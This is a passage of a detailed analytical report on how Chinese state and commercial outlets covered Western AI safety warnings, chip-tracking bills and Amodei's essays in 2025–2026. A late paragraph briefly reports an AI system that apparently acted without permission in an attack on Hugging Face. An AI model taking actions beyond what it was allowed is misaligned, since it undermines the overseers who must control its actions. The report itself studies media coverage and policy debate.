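CGTN provides a fairer comparison, because it published unsigned articles about both bills. Its *Will your next chip come with a tracker?* (2025) mentioned unnamed experts who warned of far-reaching consequences, but nobody who supported the chip bill. The article's history of American surveillance included the Clipper chip, a 1990s device that would have let police listen to encrypted calls, and the PRISM programme that Edward Snowden exposed. CGTN's report on SB 1047 had quoted both supporters and opponents.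 The two articles therefore differ in tone, though the chip article was a feature and some of the SB 1047 report came from news agencies.

CGTN was also less careful with the facts this time, stating that the Chip Security Act "includes provisions for a remote kill switch". None of the methods named in the July draft would switch off a chip, although the draft lets the commerce secretary approve others. Zeng wrote more cautiously that the bill could "potentially" allow remote disabling. *Why the U.S. Chip Security Act raises alarms* (Durdu, 2025), an opinion article CGTN had published two days earlier, described the bill's requirements as location checks and reports of suspected diversion.

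Neither Xinhua nor CGTN mentioned SB 1047's kill switch, a requirement that developers be able to shut down their models. It has little in common with a kill switch in an exported chip except the name. Under SB 1047, a Californian company would have controlled the switch for its own model, while a switch in an exported chip could let an American agency disable a computer that a Chinese company had paid for. Chinese objections to such a chip don't imply opposition to Senator Kennedy's bill of September 2026, whose shutdown mechanism was also for developers' own systems.

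Durdu, a foreign affairs specialist who writes regularly for CGTN, was milder and more informative than Zeng. Durdu accepted that the chip bill grew out of "legitimate national security concerns", but warned that hackers could exploit tracking devices and that American allies might lose trust in the chips. The article also included Nvidia's denial that its chips contained kill switches or backdoors. Zeng quoted Reber's attack on kill switches but omitted the denial.

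Both commentators opposed the bill in articles published on 15 August, but they disagreed about existing trackers. Reuters had reported that week that American authorities were secretly putting location devices in some shipments of advanced chips. Only Zeng rejected this practice, treating it as proof of the "surveillance empire". Durdu thought it showed that officials could enforce export controls without building surveillance into the chips themselves.

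Lan's Beijing Review article followed ten days later. Two of its sentences, on the lawmakers' proposals and the regulator's summons to Nvidia, nearly match sentences in Zeng's commentary. Lan may have copied them from Zeng, or both may have drawn on an earlier text. Either way, the article adds little independent evidence about how Chinese journalists judged the chip bill. However, it separates domestic frameworks from chip tracking, a distinction that is not in Zeng's commentary and appears to be Lan's own.

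The comparison does not include Global Times. A web search found no coverage of the Chip Security Act in the newspaper, but one search is weak evidence that none exists, especially since the newspaper often attacks export controls.

### Whether domestic safety rules drew the containment charge

None of the articles found for this report described SB 1047, SB 53 or any other American law on AI developers as a plan to hold China back. The evidence is thin, consisting mainly of two English-language reports on one vetoed state bill and Lan's brief mention of a voluntary framework. Xinhua and CGTN did not present SB 1047 as a threat to Chinese AI, though they could have. Its opponents, including Meta, said it would discourage companies from releasing open models, and some Chinese developers were building on Meta's models at the time.

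The Global Times article of 16 September 2026 on the two American camps came closest to accusing the United States of using domestic AI rules to contain China. But it did not discuss any bill, and it attacked Amodei's version of a slowdown, which included tighter export controls. It therefore can't show how Global Times would treat a safety law that did not target China.

A law like SB 1047 would be hard to present as an attempt to contain China, because it would impose costs and delays on American companies while Chinese ones carried on. Chinese editors could be calm about the bill whether they sympathised with its aims or just thought it would not hurt China.

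The bill under negotiation in the Senate could make it harder to distinguish a rule on American developers from a restriction on China. A government that can block a model on safety grounds might also decide who may use it, as the commerce department already did without such a law in its June order to Anthropic. If officials used the new power to keep models from foreigners but not from Americans, Chinese newspapers would have good reason to call the law a restriction on China.

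## Whether Chinese outlets follow one official line

Within eleven months, Xinhua and CGTN reported one American AI bill calmly and attacked another. The propaganda authorities may have told the outlets how to treat each subject, or editors may have decided for themselves, with their readers and owners in mind. Good evidence supports both explanations. The authorities decide what outlets may not print, and editors borrow much of their vocabulary from official statements, but the coverage varies too much for a single set of instructions to explain it.

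### What the censors remove

The Chinese state can have any article taken off the country's internet, and it has used that power on articles about AI. Lawfare, an American site about law and national security, reports that censors have suppressed calls for the government to allow foreign AI tools, questions about whether China was becoming an "AI island" cut off from the rest of the world, and warnings that widespread use of AI would lower the quality of creative work. When Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, warned that big-data surveillance and a proposed national system of online identity would greatly expand state control, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account, and state media attacked her.

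All of these writers criticised Chinese policy or questioned the spread of AI, which the government promotes. A foreigner who fears that American labs will lose control of their models is not criticising the Chinese government, so the censors have less reason to interfere.

Even when state outlets have to be positive about Chinese technology, some are more positive than others. After most of the robots in a 2025 half marathon failed to finish, Xinhua wrote of "infinite possibilities". Southern Metropolis Daily, from the same Guangdong press group as 21st Century Business Herald, noted the race's "many problems", according to the China Media Project.

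### Duff's study of 61 sources

The best evidence that coverage varies is a count in *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026). Calvin Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical who had served in Hong Kong, did the research during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI. He collected 61 sources from mainland China about four long Western essays that predicted superintelligence within a few years. The sources included news articles, WeChat posts and discussions on the question-and-answer site Zhihu.

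| Essay | Main argument | Chinese articles | Likely total readership | Share mentioning US-China competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Situational Awareness", by Leopold Aschenbrenner | America should keep its dominance with a state project like the one that built the atomic bomb | 13 | Hundreds of thousands | Not published |
| "Superintelligence Strategy", by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang | States may deter one another from building superintelligence | 6 | Hundreds of thousands | Not published |
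| "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo and others | A scenario in which America and China race to superintelligence | More than 20 | More than 1 million | 60% |
| "The Adolescence of Technology", by Dario Amodei | The main risks of powerful AI and how to defend against them | More than 20 | More than 1 million | 18% |

Duff classed 85 per cent of the sources, or about 52, as neutral, meaning that they took no position on the essay. Duff does not say in the published study which side the other nine or so took. Duff described the general pattern as "serious, sympathetic engagement", a stronger claim than the figure supports. Someone who summarises an essay without comment may agree with it, disagree with it or want to attract readers with a dramatic story.

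Some of Duff's examples do show sympathy. The day after Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology" in January 2026, AI Era published a breathless but faithful summary and called him "gentle and elegant". A Zhihu user compared humanity to passengers discussing where to have dinner in a car whose front has already gone over a cliff. In April, several sites carried a Chinese commentary on a panel about extinction risk that Senator Bernie Sanders held with Xue Lan, a leading scholar of technology policy, and Zeng Yi. The commentary emphasised Sanders's fears and his idea of a treaty like Cold War nuclear agreements.

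State-affiliated organisations were a small part of the sample. Duff found that The Paper had picked up "AI 2027" and Amodei's essay, and that a state-backed think tank had discussed "Superintelligence Strategy". The state's share was slightly larger than this, because Duff counted 21st Century Business Herald, which is also state-affiliated, among the technology and financial outlets that covered all four essays extensively.

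Coverage in China was wide and mostly unpolitical, and people there could read the originals freely. Duff inferred from this that China had "no coherent, state-led narrative" about transformative AI. The inference is reasonable for commercial tech media in the spring of 2026, but much weaker for Xinhua, People's Daily and Global Times, which are not among the outlets Duff named. Their editors may have had no interest in long foreign essays, or may have thought the subject too delicate.

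A long essay is easier for Beijing to ignore than a news event such as an American executive's demand for chip controls before a summit. Duff's study appeared on 18 May, four months before that demand. It has no methods section, and two searches did not find a longer version. Duff thanked several people for comments but did not mention a second reader checking the classifications, so the line between "neutral" and "sympathetic" apparently depends on one person's judgement.

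### The missing passages about China

Competition between the United States and China was a central theme of all four essays, but only 43 per cent of the Chinese sources mentioned it, usually in passing. For Amodei's essay, the figure was 18 per cent, or about four articles.

Amodei's January essay, as Duff summarised it, described the Chinese Communist Party as an existential threat with a clear path to an "AI-enabled totalitarian nightmare". Wallstreetcn published a nearly complete translation but greatly changed the argument by cutting the paragraph that singled out the Party. It kept Amodei's general discussion of how authoritarian governments might misuse AI. A headhunting firm's translation replaced the Party with "large state entities", and a technology account wrote about misuse of AI "for seizing power" without saying who might seize it.

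Chinese writers had done the same to "AI 2027" a year earlier. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, an analysis from April 2025, examined nine items that appeared within days of the forecast. AI Era's article, which Sina Finance and then The Paper republished, removed every Chinese event from the timeline. A user of the video site Bilibili uploaded a podcast interview with two of the forecasters only up to the section on the race with China.

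Less prominent writers kept more of the forecast. One blogger covered the race it predicts, including the theft of American models by Chinese spies, but called China "East Big" (东大). A post on a site for programmers even mentioned Taiwan, under a title that called the forecast science fiction. The post had 24 views two weeks later.

The analysis attributes the cuts mainly to self-censorship. The "AI 2027" website was open to anyone in China, although it described a coup against the Party and a Chinese AI that betrays its makers. Censors determined to suppress the story would presumably have blocked the original, so writers and editors probably removed the dangerous parts to protect themselves. According to the analysis, however, outsiders cannot tell whether the writer, the editor, the publisher or a higher authority made a particular cut. Duff agrees that self-censorship is the most likely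 explanation and adds that Chinese readers may care more about new technology than about geopolitics.

The Zhihu discussion of "AI 2027" counts against that second explanation. It received more than 155,000 views, and many respondents complained that the forecast was biased against China. These readers were interested in the geopolitics but disliked how the forecast handled it. An editor who cut the passages about China therefore avoided offending readers as well as censors.

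This also weakens the finding that the coverage was sympathetic. Readers who saw Amodei described as gentle and elegant in January had mostly not seen what he wrote about their government. In September, his demands about China were the main news.

The two essays' rates probably differ because the race with China is the plot of "AI 2027", so a summary without it makes little sense, whereas Amodei's essay still makes sense if an editor removes his paragraph on the Party. Repeating a claim that the Party threatens the world is also riskier than mentioning that two countries compete.

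ChinaTalk's *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek* reported, with some surprise, that several WeChat accounts had instead translated its interview with Amodei in full, including his views on export controls. A strict instruction to remove such material would have made those translations very risky. But even without an order, people who censor themselves are responding to the state's power.

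### How official views of AI safety changed

Editors who want to stay safe look to official statements for guidance, and those statements have changed a good deal. Before 2021 Chinese leaders often called for AI to be safe, reliable and controllable. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, judged that they mostly meant national security and China's own control over the technology. Matt Sheehan described the later changes in stages:

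- September 2021: an expert committee of the science ministry listed keeping AI "always under human control" among six ethical norms. Only one ministry stood behind the document.
- October 2023: Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative included nearly the same words, which gave them the authority of the top leadership.
- November 2023: China signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on the risks of the most advanced AI, at a summit in Britain.
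- July 2024: the Party's Central Committee called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" in a major policy document.

The last of these, the call for oversight, is the most revealing because it follows passages on disasters, food and drug safety, and biological threats, while the document covers AI-generated content in a separate section. Sheehan therefore concluded that the Party was thinking of large-scale dangers to the public rather than politically awkward chatbots. A follow-up article in People's Daily called for research into "frontier safety technology" and for keeping general-purpose large models controllable. It is unclear how People's Daily treated the warnings of 2023, but by the following summer it had raised a related concern.

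Some of this influence went from experts to leaders. Chinese academics have more say in technology policy than company executives do, according to Sheehan, and several of the most respected academics were warning about catastrophe by 2023. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) trace part of the change to Western initiatives. They found that the participation of senior Chinese figures in the extinction statement and the British summit made AI safety a legitimate policy subject, though a lower priority than economic growth.

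The China AI Safety and Development Association, the institute that Singer and colleagues studied, began work in February 2025. It represents China in talks with similar bodies abroad, but unlike the British and American institutes, it did not test AI models itself. Singer and colleagues thought the government probably backed it mainly to take part in global discussions. Officials also had a practical reason to sign the Bletchley Declaration, since they feared that other countries would make the rules without them.

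Chinese policy advisers still repeat the Party's saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. Officials also do not always take up what their experts write. *AI Safety in China #24*, a newsletter from the consultancy Concordia AI, describes a report for the World Internet Conference, a body close to the internet regulator. The report proposed international emergency plans under which countries could suspend risky experiments and stop the release of dangerous models. The official accounts of the conference's opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not discuss its safety.

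Loss of control also competes for attention with more familiar worries, such as unemployment. Sheehan found in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that fear of unemployment had risen sharply over two years and now appeared in policy documents and state media.

### What Xi's speech lets newspapers write

Xi gave the clearest guidance before the September dispute when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, by Stanford University's DigiChina project, treated his decision to speak as a sign of how much the subject mattered to the government. In the official English text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026), he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". He also said that governments must "constantly refine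 measures to forestall loss of control".

Immediately after his call for human control, Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. An editor could conclude from Xi's remarks that losing control of AI is a real danger and that some governments use security as an excuse, and the "Cold War playbook" article made both points.

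After such a speech, a state newspaper can attack a person who gives a warning, but it can't easily deny the danger. A People's Daily editorial that called alarm about AI a "hoax", as President Trump did that September, would have contradicted Xi. State media have more room to argue about extinction, which Xi did not mention, so Hu Xijin could doubt that AI would kill everyone without disagreeing with him.

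Newspapers can also leave out the danger of losing control of AI. Global Times' *Facing the questions of the AI era* (2026), published the day after the speech, listed Xi's four proposals and repeated that AI should be "secure and controllable", but did not mention human control or the loss of it. Most of the article was about who benefits from new technology, with a long passage on the plunder and colonial wars that followed Europe's industrial revolutions. It said AI could become a barrier to development if governments managed it badly. Editors were evidently free to choose which part of the official position to emphasise, even when reporting Xi's speech.

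Foreign admirers of the speech were selective in the other direction. MIRI, an American group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, listed Xi's remark on loss of control first among the examples in its memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) and left out his complaint about national security. It also wrote that he "warned that AI could escape human control", which is a little stronger than what he said, because he promised measures against that outcome without describing how it might happen.

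In July 2023 Zeng Yi told the United Nations Security Council that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. Global Times, which attacked Amodei in 2026, published the Chinese scientist's speech the next day, three months before Xi announced his first governance initiative. MIRI's memo takes its text of the speech from the newspaper.

### Similar words in September 2026

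By September, ministries and newspapers were using much the same language about American AI policy. On 28 July the commerce ministry condemned proposed sanctions on Chinese AI companies as "AI hegemony", according to Caixin's *China Condemns Proposed U.S. AI Sanctions as 'Hegemony'* (2026). On 9 September it replied to the accusations of distillation by charging America with pursuing "technological hegemony and computing power monopoly", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). A week later, Qi's summary of Chinese experts' views also used the phrase "technological hegemony".

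The language is similar, but "hegemony" has been a standard Chinese word for American power for decades. A reporter would not need an instruction to use it, and a telecoms analyst who follows the news would probably use it unprompted. The argument about Anthropic's motives also predates the ministries' statements. On 1 June Liang and Hu called Anthropic's paper on China closer to a lobbying document than to independent research. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University found that an earlier policy essay by Amodei overlapped closely with his company's commercial interests.

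A post at the end of August from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with CCTV, is stronger evidence of guidance. Foreign reporters watch the account because officials often use it to signal their thinking. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) described the post as a list of conditions for talks with Washington. The United States would have to prove that its AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules, presumably as Chinese companies. Both sides would have to distinguish "genuine security threats" from "mere technological competition". The post also accused Anthropic of bad behaviour.

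Two weeks before Amodei's essay, an account close to officials had named his company as an offender and drawn the distinction that Global Times would use against him. Any editor could have read the post, and a public signal like this can lead several newspapers to run similar articles without a private order. The post did demand safety rules for American companies, though, and Amodei was about to ask for outside evaluators himself.

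*Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that Global Times attacked the essay on Sunday 13 September and that the foreign ministry commented only on Monday, when a journalist asked. This timing is weak evidence that the newspaper acted alone, because the ministry gives its regular press conferences on weekdays and its spokesman could hardly have replied much sooner.

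The difference in tone is more informative. The spokesman criticised fearmongering and called for cooperation, but in the remarks Castillo and Chan quoted, he did not accuse Amodei of planning a Cold War. They also reported that the head of the Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. Like Global Times, officials criticised an American executive and described AI as dangerous in the same period.

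### What republication proves

People's Daily Online reprinted the Global Times report on Amodei's commercial motives less than fourteen hours after it appeared. This shows that editors at the Party's central newspaper found the report acceptable for foreign readers. They would not have run it if they thought it contradicted official policy.

People's Daily owns Global Times, so its website was reprinting a subsidiary's report, which takes little effort or thought. The reprint does not prove that anyone ordered the report or its republication, or that People's Daily would have made the charge in its own name. A People's Daily editorial on Amodei would have been much better evidence of an official line.

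Reprinting an article does not necessarily mean that an outlet follows China's official line, since outlets that Chinese officials do not run also carry these articles. Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO's China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as 'Hostile' and 'Groundless'* (2026) was the same report, which the Russian state agency published three days later under a shorter headline. The Global Times article on Xi's speech also appeared on the website of Australia's main news agency, but as a press release, with a notice below it saying that the agency had played no part in creating it.

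State outlets also republish articles from commercial ones. The Paper, a state outlet, ran an article on "AI 2027" that came from AI Era, a private company. AI Era had already cut the scenario's Chinese events, but a reader who saw the article only on The Paper's site might have blamed the state for the omission.

### Signs of tighter control

The 2025 analysis of "AI 2027" coverage listed three signs that would suggest Beijing had begun to treat advanced AI as a critical security matter: more consistent blocking of foreign forecasts, more uniform discussion within China, and official messages about the country's AI abilities and ambitions.

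The first of these had not happened by September 2026. Global Times' website reported the Anthropic researchers' fear of extinction, and commercial sites discussed it at length. The third had happened, though Chinese leaders had been promoting such messages for years. Xi presented China as a supplier of open technology to poorer countries, and Global Times boasted about downloads of Chinese models.

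The evidence that Chinese outlets follow one official line is mixed. Global Times and China Daily gave nearly the same account of Amodei's motives within days of each other. In the same week, China Newsweek examined Jacob Coxon's fears without presenting them as an American plot, but Coxon, a researcher, had asked for nothing concerning China. The outlets agreed most closely when Amodei had attacked China directly, a subject on which editors would be most likely to agree without being told to.

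China Daily changed its tone on 23 September, a week after charging that Amodei wanted to "blunt China's AI advance", when it published a signed column by Zhou Shuchun, *AI needs a steering wheel more than it needs brakes* (2026). Zhou opened with the "rare display of unity" among Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk and fairly summarised their case as a wish to buy time for managing the risks. Zhou attributed to Vice-President JD Vance the suspicion that AI companies want rules to block competitors. Zhou called fears of AI outrunning human control "not entirely unfounded" and cited the attack on Hugging Face, adding that a Chinese company had helped to resolve it.

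Zhou also took the attack as a sign that models were learning to improve themselves. That doesn't follow, because a system can act without permission and still be no better at building its successor. But the mistake made the danger look greater. The column's milder tone may have been Zhou's own, or it may have suited a government that wanted a calm summit, since the column appeared a day before Xi and Trump were due to meet and discuss AI.

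## What decides how a warning is received

Within a week in September 2026, China Daily accused Amodei of wanting to blunt China's AI and then printed Zhou Shuchun's fair summary of his case. The newspaper's owner and readers were the same throughout, so they cannot explain the difference. At least four other things might decide whether Chinese outlets honour a Western warning or attack it:

- who speaks, since outlets may trust a scientist more than the head of a company
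- whether the speaker also asks for measures against China, such as export controls
- whether Chinese experts take part, which may make a warning harder to attack
- how well China and the United States are getting on that month

The pause letter, Hinton's speeches and Amodei's September essay differ in several of these features at once. Three more warnings, from October 2025 to July 2026, combine them in other ways.

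### The call to ban superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, released its Statement on Superintelligence. The signatories wanted a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The institute later counted almost 65,000 signatories, including eight Nobel laureates and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University. Zeng Yi has said that he and Xue Lan, also of Tsinghua, backed the statement. All three help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, according to MIRI, so the Chinese supporters included people with some official standing.

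A reporter could easily have missed the statement's non-Western signatories, because Hardin's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, introduced it with Western names such as Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and Stephen Fry. RTHK, Hong Kong's public broadcaster, covered the statement neutrally the same day in *Over 700 leaders urge caution in super AI race* (2025), which mentioned Bannon and Prince Harry. The headline was milder than the text, which reported a call to end the development of such systems. It is unclear how mainland state outlets reported the statement that week.

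The best evidence from state media came almost four months later. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), published on 13 February, excerpted an interview with Zeng by Peng Fei, a commentator at People's Daily. Zeng said that a superintelligence whose goals differed even slightly from human values could cause a catastrophe, because its abilities would magnify the error. The usual way of teaching values to AI is to have people rate a model's answers and then train it to favour the ones they prefer. Zeng expected this to fail with superintelligence. He hoped that such a system could develop its own empathy and moral intuition. Until then, he said, safety had to come first, even if that made a model somewhat less capable.

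Zeng also said that countries with advanced AI had a greater duty to prevent its reckless development. That would include China, though he did not say so. He praised Beijing's Global AI Governance Initiative and did not accuse the United States of anything.

China Daily presented the warning sympathetically but softened it. Its introduction called the proposed prohibition "temporary" and did not mention that Zeng supported it. The excerpts ended with his view that it was better to "slow down a bit", which is much weaker than a ban. The newspaper added its usual notice that the views might not be its own. Still, a commentator from People's Daily, the Party's central newspaper, had sought out a supporter of the ban and let him make his case. This links the sincere-concern reading more closely to People's Daily than anything in the 2023 coverage does.

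### Bernie Sanders's panel

Senator Bernie Sanders held a public discussion of extinction risk at the US Capitol on the evening of 29 April 2026 (30 April in Beijing). Xue Lan and Zeng Yi took part alongside Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal. Pekingnology, a newsletter about China, published a transcript titled *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*.

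Zeng told Sanders that nobody had a practical way to keep superintelligence from causing catastrophe. He thought control depended on whether people handed decisions to AI and whether they could still tell when to step in. The second was becoming harder because AI processes information too fast for people to spot the danger. Xue was more concerned with governments. He said international efforts were fragmented, and that rivalry between the major AI countries made effective safeguards hard to design. In I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), a transcript from his institute at Tsinghua, he called the story of an American-Chinese AI race inaccurate and proposed joint work on safety standards and emergency protocols.

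The Chinese guests made some Americans more suspicious of the event. Pekingnology quoted Fox News on Sanders "cozying up to Chinese AI governance officials" and a Washington Post editorial that called his idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi, scientists from the two countries could do the same, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). These critics treated a warning as cover for the rival country's interests, much as Global Times did with Amodei's essay that September.

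The Chinese coverage that can be traced was friendlier. Several websites carried the sympathetic commentary that Duff found. Xue's institute, I-AIIG, published its own account, *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), which described losing control of AI as a plausible outcome and praised a "rare alignment" between the scholars. The account overstated their agreement. In Pekingnology's transcript, Zeng respectfully disagreed with Krueger's bleak picture of the future because he thought a superintelligence could turn out to be extremely altruistic.

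The institute had an interest in the event because its dean spoke there, and a university website is not a state news outlet. A few searches found no report of the panel by Xinhua, People's Daily or Global Times, so how they treated it is unknown.

### The letter from AI company employees

The third warning, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came from employees of the leading AI companies and was released on 28 July. They wrote that AI might soon do AI research by itself, and that its abilities could then grow faster than people could understand or control them. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, but they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for slowing this kind of development if necessary. The letter had 1,134 signatures by the next morning and 1,171 at a later count.

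The employees proposed nothing against China. They mentioned other countries only indirectly, when they said that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone.

Two news searches found Chinese reports of the letter only in commercial outlets. The portal Phoenix (凤凰网) carried two on 29 July, neither of which mentioned China. *上千名员工呼吁美国政府控制AI发展 OpenAI CEO奥特曼表态* (2026), based on a Business Insider story, reported that Amodei was among the signatories and included Sam Altman's remark that the industry had to find a way to slow down that didn't look like regulatory capture or collusion between the leading labs. *1100名AI巨头员工联名上书，要求美国放慢AI发展速度* (2026) summarised a Bloomberg report in a few neutral paragraphs.

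*OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), a livelier article that Huxiu (虎嗅网) republished from a WeChat account, contrasted the letter with the 2023 pause letter. Outsiders had led the first campaign and demanded a halt, while insiders now wanted brakes built before they were needed. The article also reported one suspicion about motives, which it attributed to academics and people in the industry, that leading companies were trying to change the rules through regulation after losing ground. This is a version of the hype reading, since it concerns companies protecting their position.

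A writer looking for an American plot could have pointed out that the employees wanted Washington to support the effort and that China had just founded its own body for governing AI. That body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, had 29 founding members, including Russia and Brazil but not the United States, Britain or the European Union (Euronews, 2026). In the West, the economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs slowed down, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. His objection suggests that Chinese editors had little cause for alarm, since a slowdown by American labs alone would help Chinese ones.

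The letter also came out during a bad week for US-China relations. China Daily published *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026) the day before, and China's commerce ministry condemned the proposed sanctions on the day the letter was released. China Daily was still attacking Washington over distillation in an editorial on 6 August. Phoenix and Huxiu did not turn against the employees despite these tensions.

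### Amodei's two essays

Amodei's essays of January and September 2026 both describe the Chinese government as a danger. Chinese writers mostly summarised the first without hostility, but many attacked the second.

The policy demands are the obvious explanation, though they were not entirely new. In January Amodei had written that America should not sell chips or chip-making tools to the Chinese Communist Party. In September he tied such controls to a slowdown that China would eventually have to join, so the whole plan could be described as a trap.

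The demands were also much easier to see in September. Most Chinese accounts of the January essay omitted the rivalry with the United States and still had plenty to report, because most of the essay was about other dangers. By September the demands themselves were news, and senior American officials were arguing in public about an American lead. An editor who cut China from the story would have missed much of the point. So the change in reception shows more about which of Amodei's views reached Chinese readers than about the views themselves.

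The outlets also differed. Most of the January coverage came from commercial tech media, while Global Times and China Daily led the criticism in September. But commercial writers also became more hostile. Huxiu reported the employees' letter without mentioning containment, then published Li Yuhua's essay about a trap for China less than two months later. Amodei had supported both proposals. The comparison is inexact because different WeChat authors wrote the two articles, but it suggests that Amodei's support alone was not enough to provoke the accusation of containment.

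The coming summit is a weaker explanation. Xi and Trump were due to meet 12 days after the September essay, but two of the other warnings also came shortly before a meeting between them, and neither is known to have drawn the containment charge in China. The superintelligence statement appeared about a week before they met in South Korea, where, according to the newsletter *AI Safety in China*, Xi spoke of "good prospects for cooperation" on AI. Sanders held his panel about two weeks before Trump's visit to Beijing.

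It is also hard to predict how a summit would affect coverage. Beijing might want its newspapers to be polite before a meeting, or to press its complaints while American officials were paying attention. China Daily's change of tone in September fits either motive. On the day the leaders met, Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026) repeated the Global Times claim that both American camps wanted to contain China. But Sputnik is Russian, and Global Times had made the claim eight days earlier, so we can't infer anything about Chinese editors from the timing.

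Relations had been better at the start of June. Fortune (2026) reported that after Trump's visit in mid-May the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. Yet on 1 June Science and Technology Daily published an article by Liang and Hu attacking Anthropic's policy paper for asking for tougher measures against China.

### Sanders and Amodei

Sanders and Amodei asked for restraint within five months of each other, and both feared that people would lose control of AI. Sanders invited two Chinese scholars to help make the case, while Amodei asked Washington to deny China chips. Nobody knows how the main state newspapers treated Sanders's panel, so the coverage compared here, as with the two essays, comes from different kinds of outlet.

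Two articles that the private site Guancha published in September allow a closer comparison, because the state of relations was the same for both. On 15 September, three days after Amodei's essay, Guancha reported that Sanders and Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, would appear together at a conference in Washington to demand limits on AI. It explained the bill by Sanders and Greg Casar to ban superintelligence, and passed on Sanders's objection to a few technology oligarchs deciding humanity's future. But Guancha's own article on the American AI giants opened by calling their fear of China absurd.

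Guancha also reported that the Sanders bill would make the United States seek an international agreement to stop other countries from developing superintelligence. Such an agreement would greatly restrict China, which has some of the strongest AI labs outside America, but Guancha raised no objection in its account of the bill. A limit that applies to everyone, including Americans, seems to provoke less anger than one that applies only to China. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty* (2026), Sanders wanted Trump and Xi to negotiate as Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did over nuclear weapons, which would give Beijing a say in the terms.

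The comparison is imperfect because the speakers also differ. Sanders, unlike Amodei, is a politician with no AI to sell, and the editors of a nationalist site have their own reasons to welcome an American senator's attacks on American billionaires.

### The cases side by side

The table includes only reception in state media, because commercial coverage is so much easier to find that it would hide the gaps.

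| Warning | Main speakers | Measures against China | Chinese experts took part | Relations that month | Reception in state media |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Scientists, with some executives | No | Yes | Poor | Partly sympathetic; Chinese executives objected |
| Hinton in Shanghai, July 2025 | Scientist | No | Yes | Mixed | Respectful |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Scientists and public figures | No | Yes | Trade dispute; leaders about to meet | Unknown at the time; sympathetic in February 2026 |
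| Amodei's essay, January 2026 | Company head | Yes | No | Unknown | Unknown, except that The Paper covered it |
| Sanders's panel, April 2026 | Senator and scientists | No | Yes | Leaders about to meet | Unknown |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Company employees and heads | No | Unknown | Tense | Unknown |
| Coxon's resignation, September 2026 | Departing researcher | No | No | Tense; leaders about to meet | Mostly sympathetic |
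| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Company head | Yes | No | Tense; leaders about to meet | Hostile |

Every case in which the reception is known fits the explanation that Chinese state media are hostile to warnings that come with measures against China. The state outlets that attacked Amodei in September had been sympathetic, or at least fair, to people who warned of similar dangers without asking for chip controls. Xinhua's and CGTN's reports on SB 1047 differed from their articles on the chip bill in the same way. Distrust of company heads cannot explain that difference, because politicians had proposed both bills.

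The January essay doesn't fit this explanation well, because it demanded chip controls and most Chinese coverage of it was still neutral. The missing passages about China partly explain the neutral coverage, but they don't show how an editor who read the whole essay would have judged it.

The state of US-China relations explains the reception of warnings least well. China Daily supported a pause in April 2023, two months after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that it accused of spying. In September 2026, Coxon and Amodei received opposite treatment within a week. Tension also did not make AI's dangers an awkward subject that month. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that the minister of state security published an essay listing six main risks from AI, including one to the political regime, on the same weekend that Global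 Times attacked Amodei.

Coxon's case also suggests that a warning doesn't need Chinese participants, since he had none. They may still help. Zeng gave China Daily a Chinese voice for an argument from an American campaign, and he could connect it to Beijing's own proposals. But whether Chinese participants join partly depends on what a warning asks for. Xue and Zeng probably wouldn't have joined Sanders if he had wanted to cut off China's chips, so some of the goodwill that seems to come from their involvement may come from his not asking for that.

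The effect of who speaks is harder to separate from the effect of what the speaker wants. Among the speakers in the table whose reception in state media is known, only one heads a company, and the same person is the only one who asked for measures against China. The speaker may matter more when a warning is read as hype. Fudan University researchers suspected that Anthropic's June report on a pause served its share sale, although their complaint did not depend on any measure against China. A company that sells AI invites questions about money whatever it proposes, whereas anyone who demands chip controls can be accused of trying to contain China.

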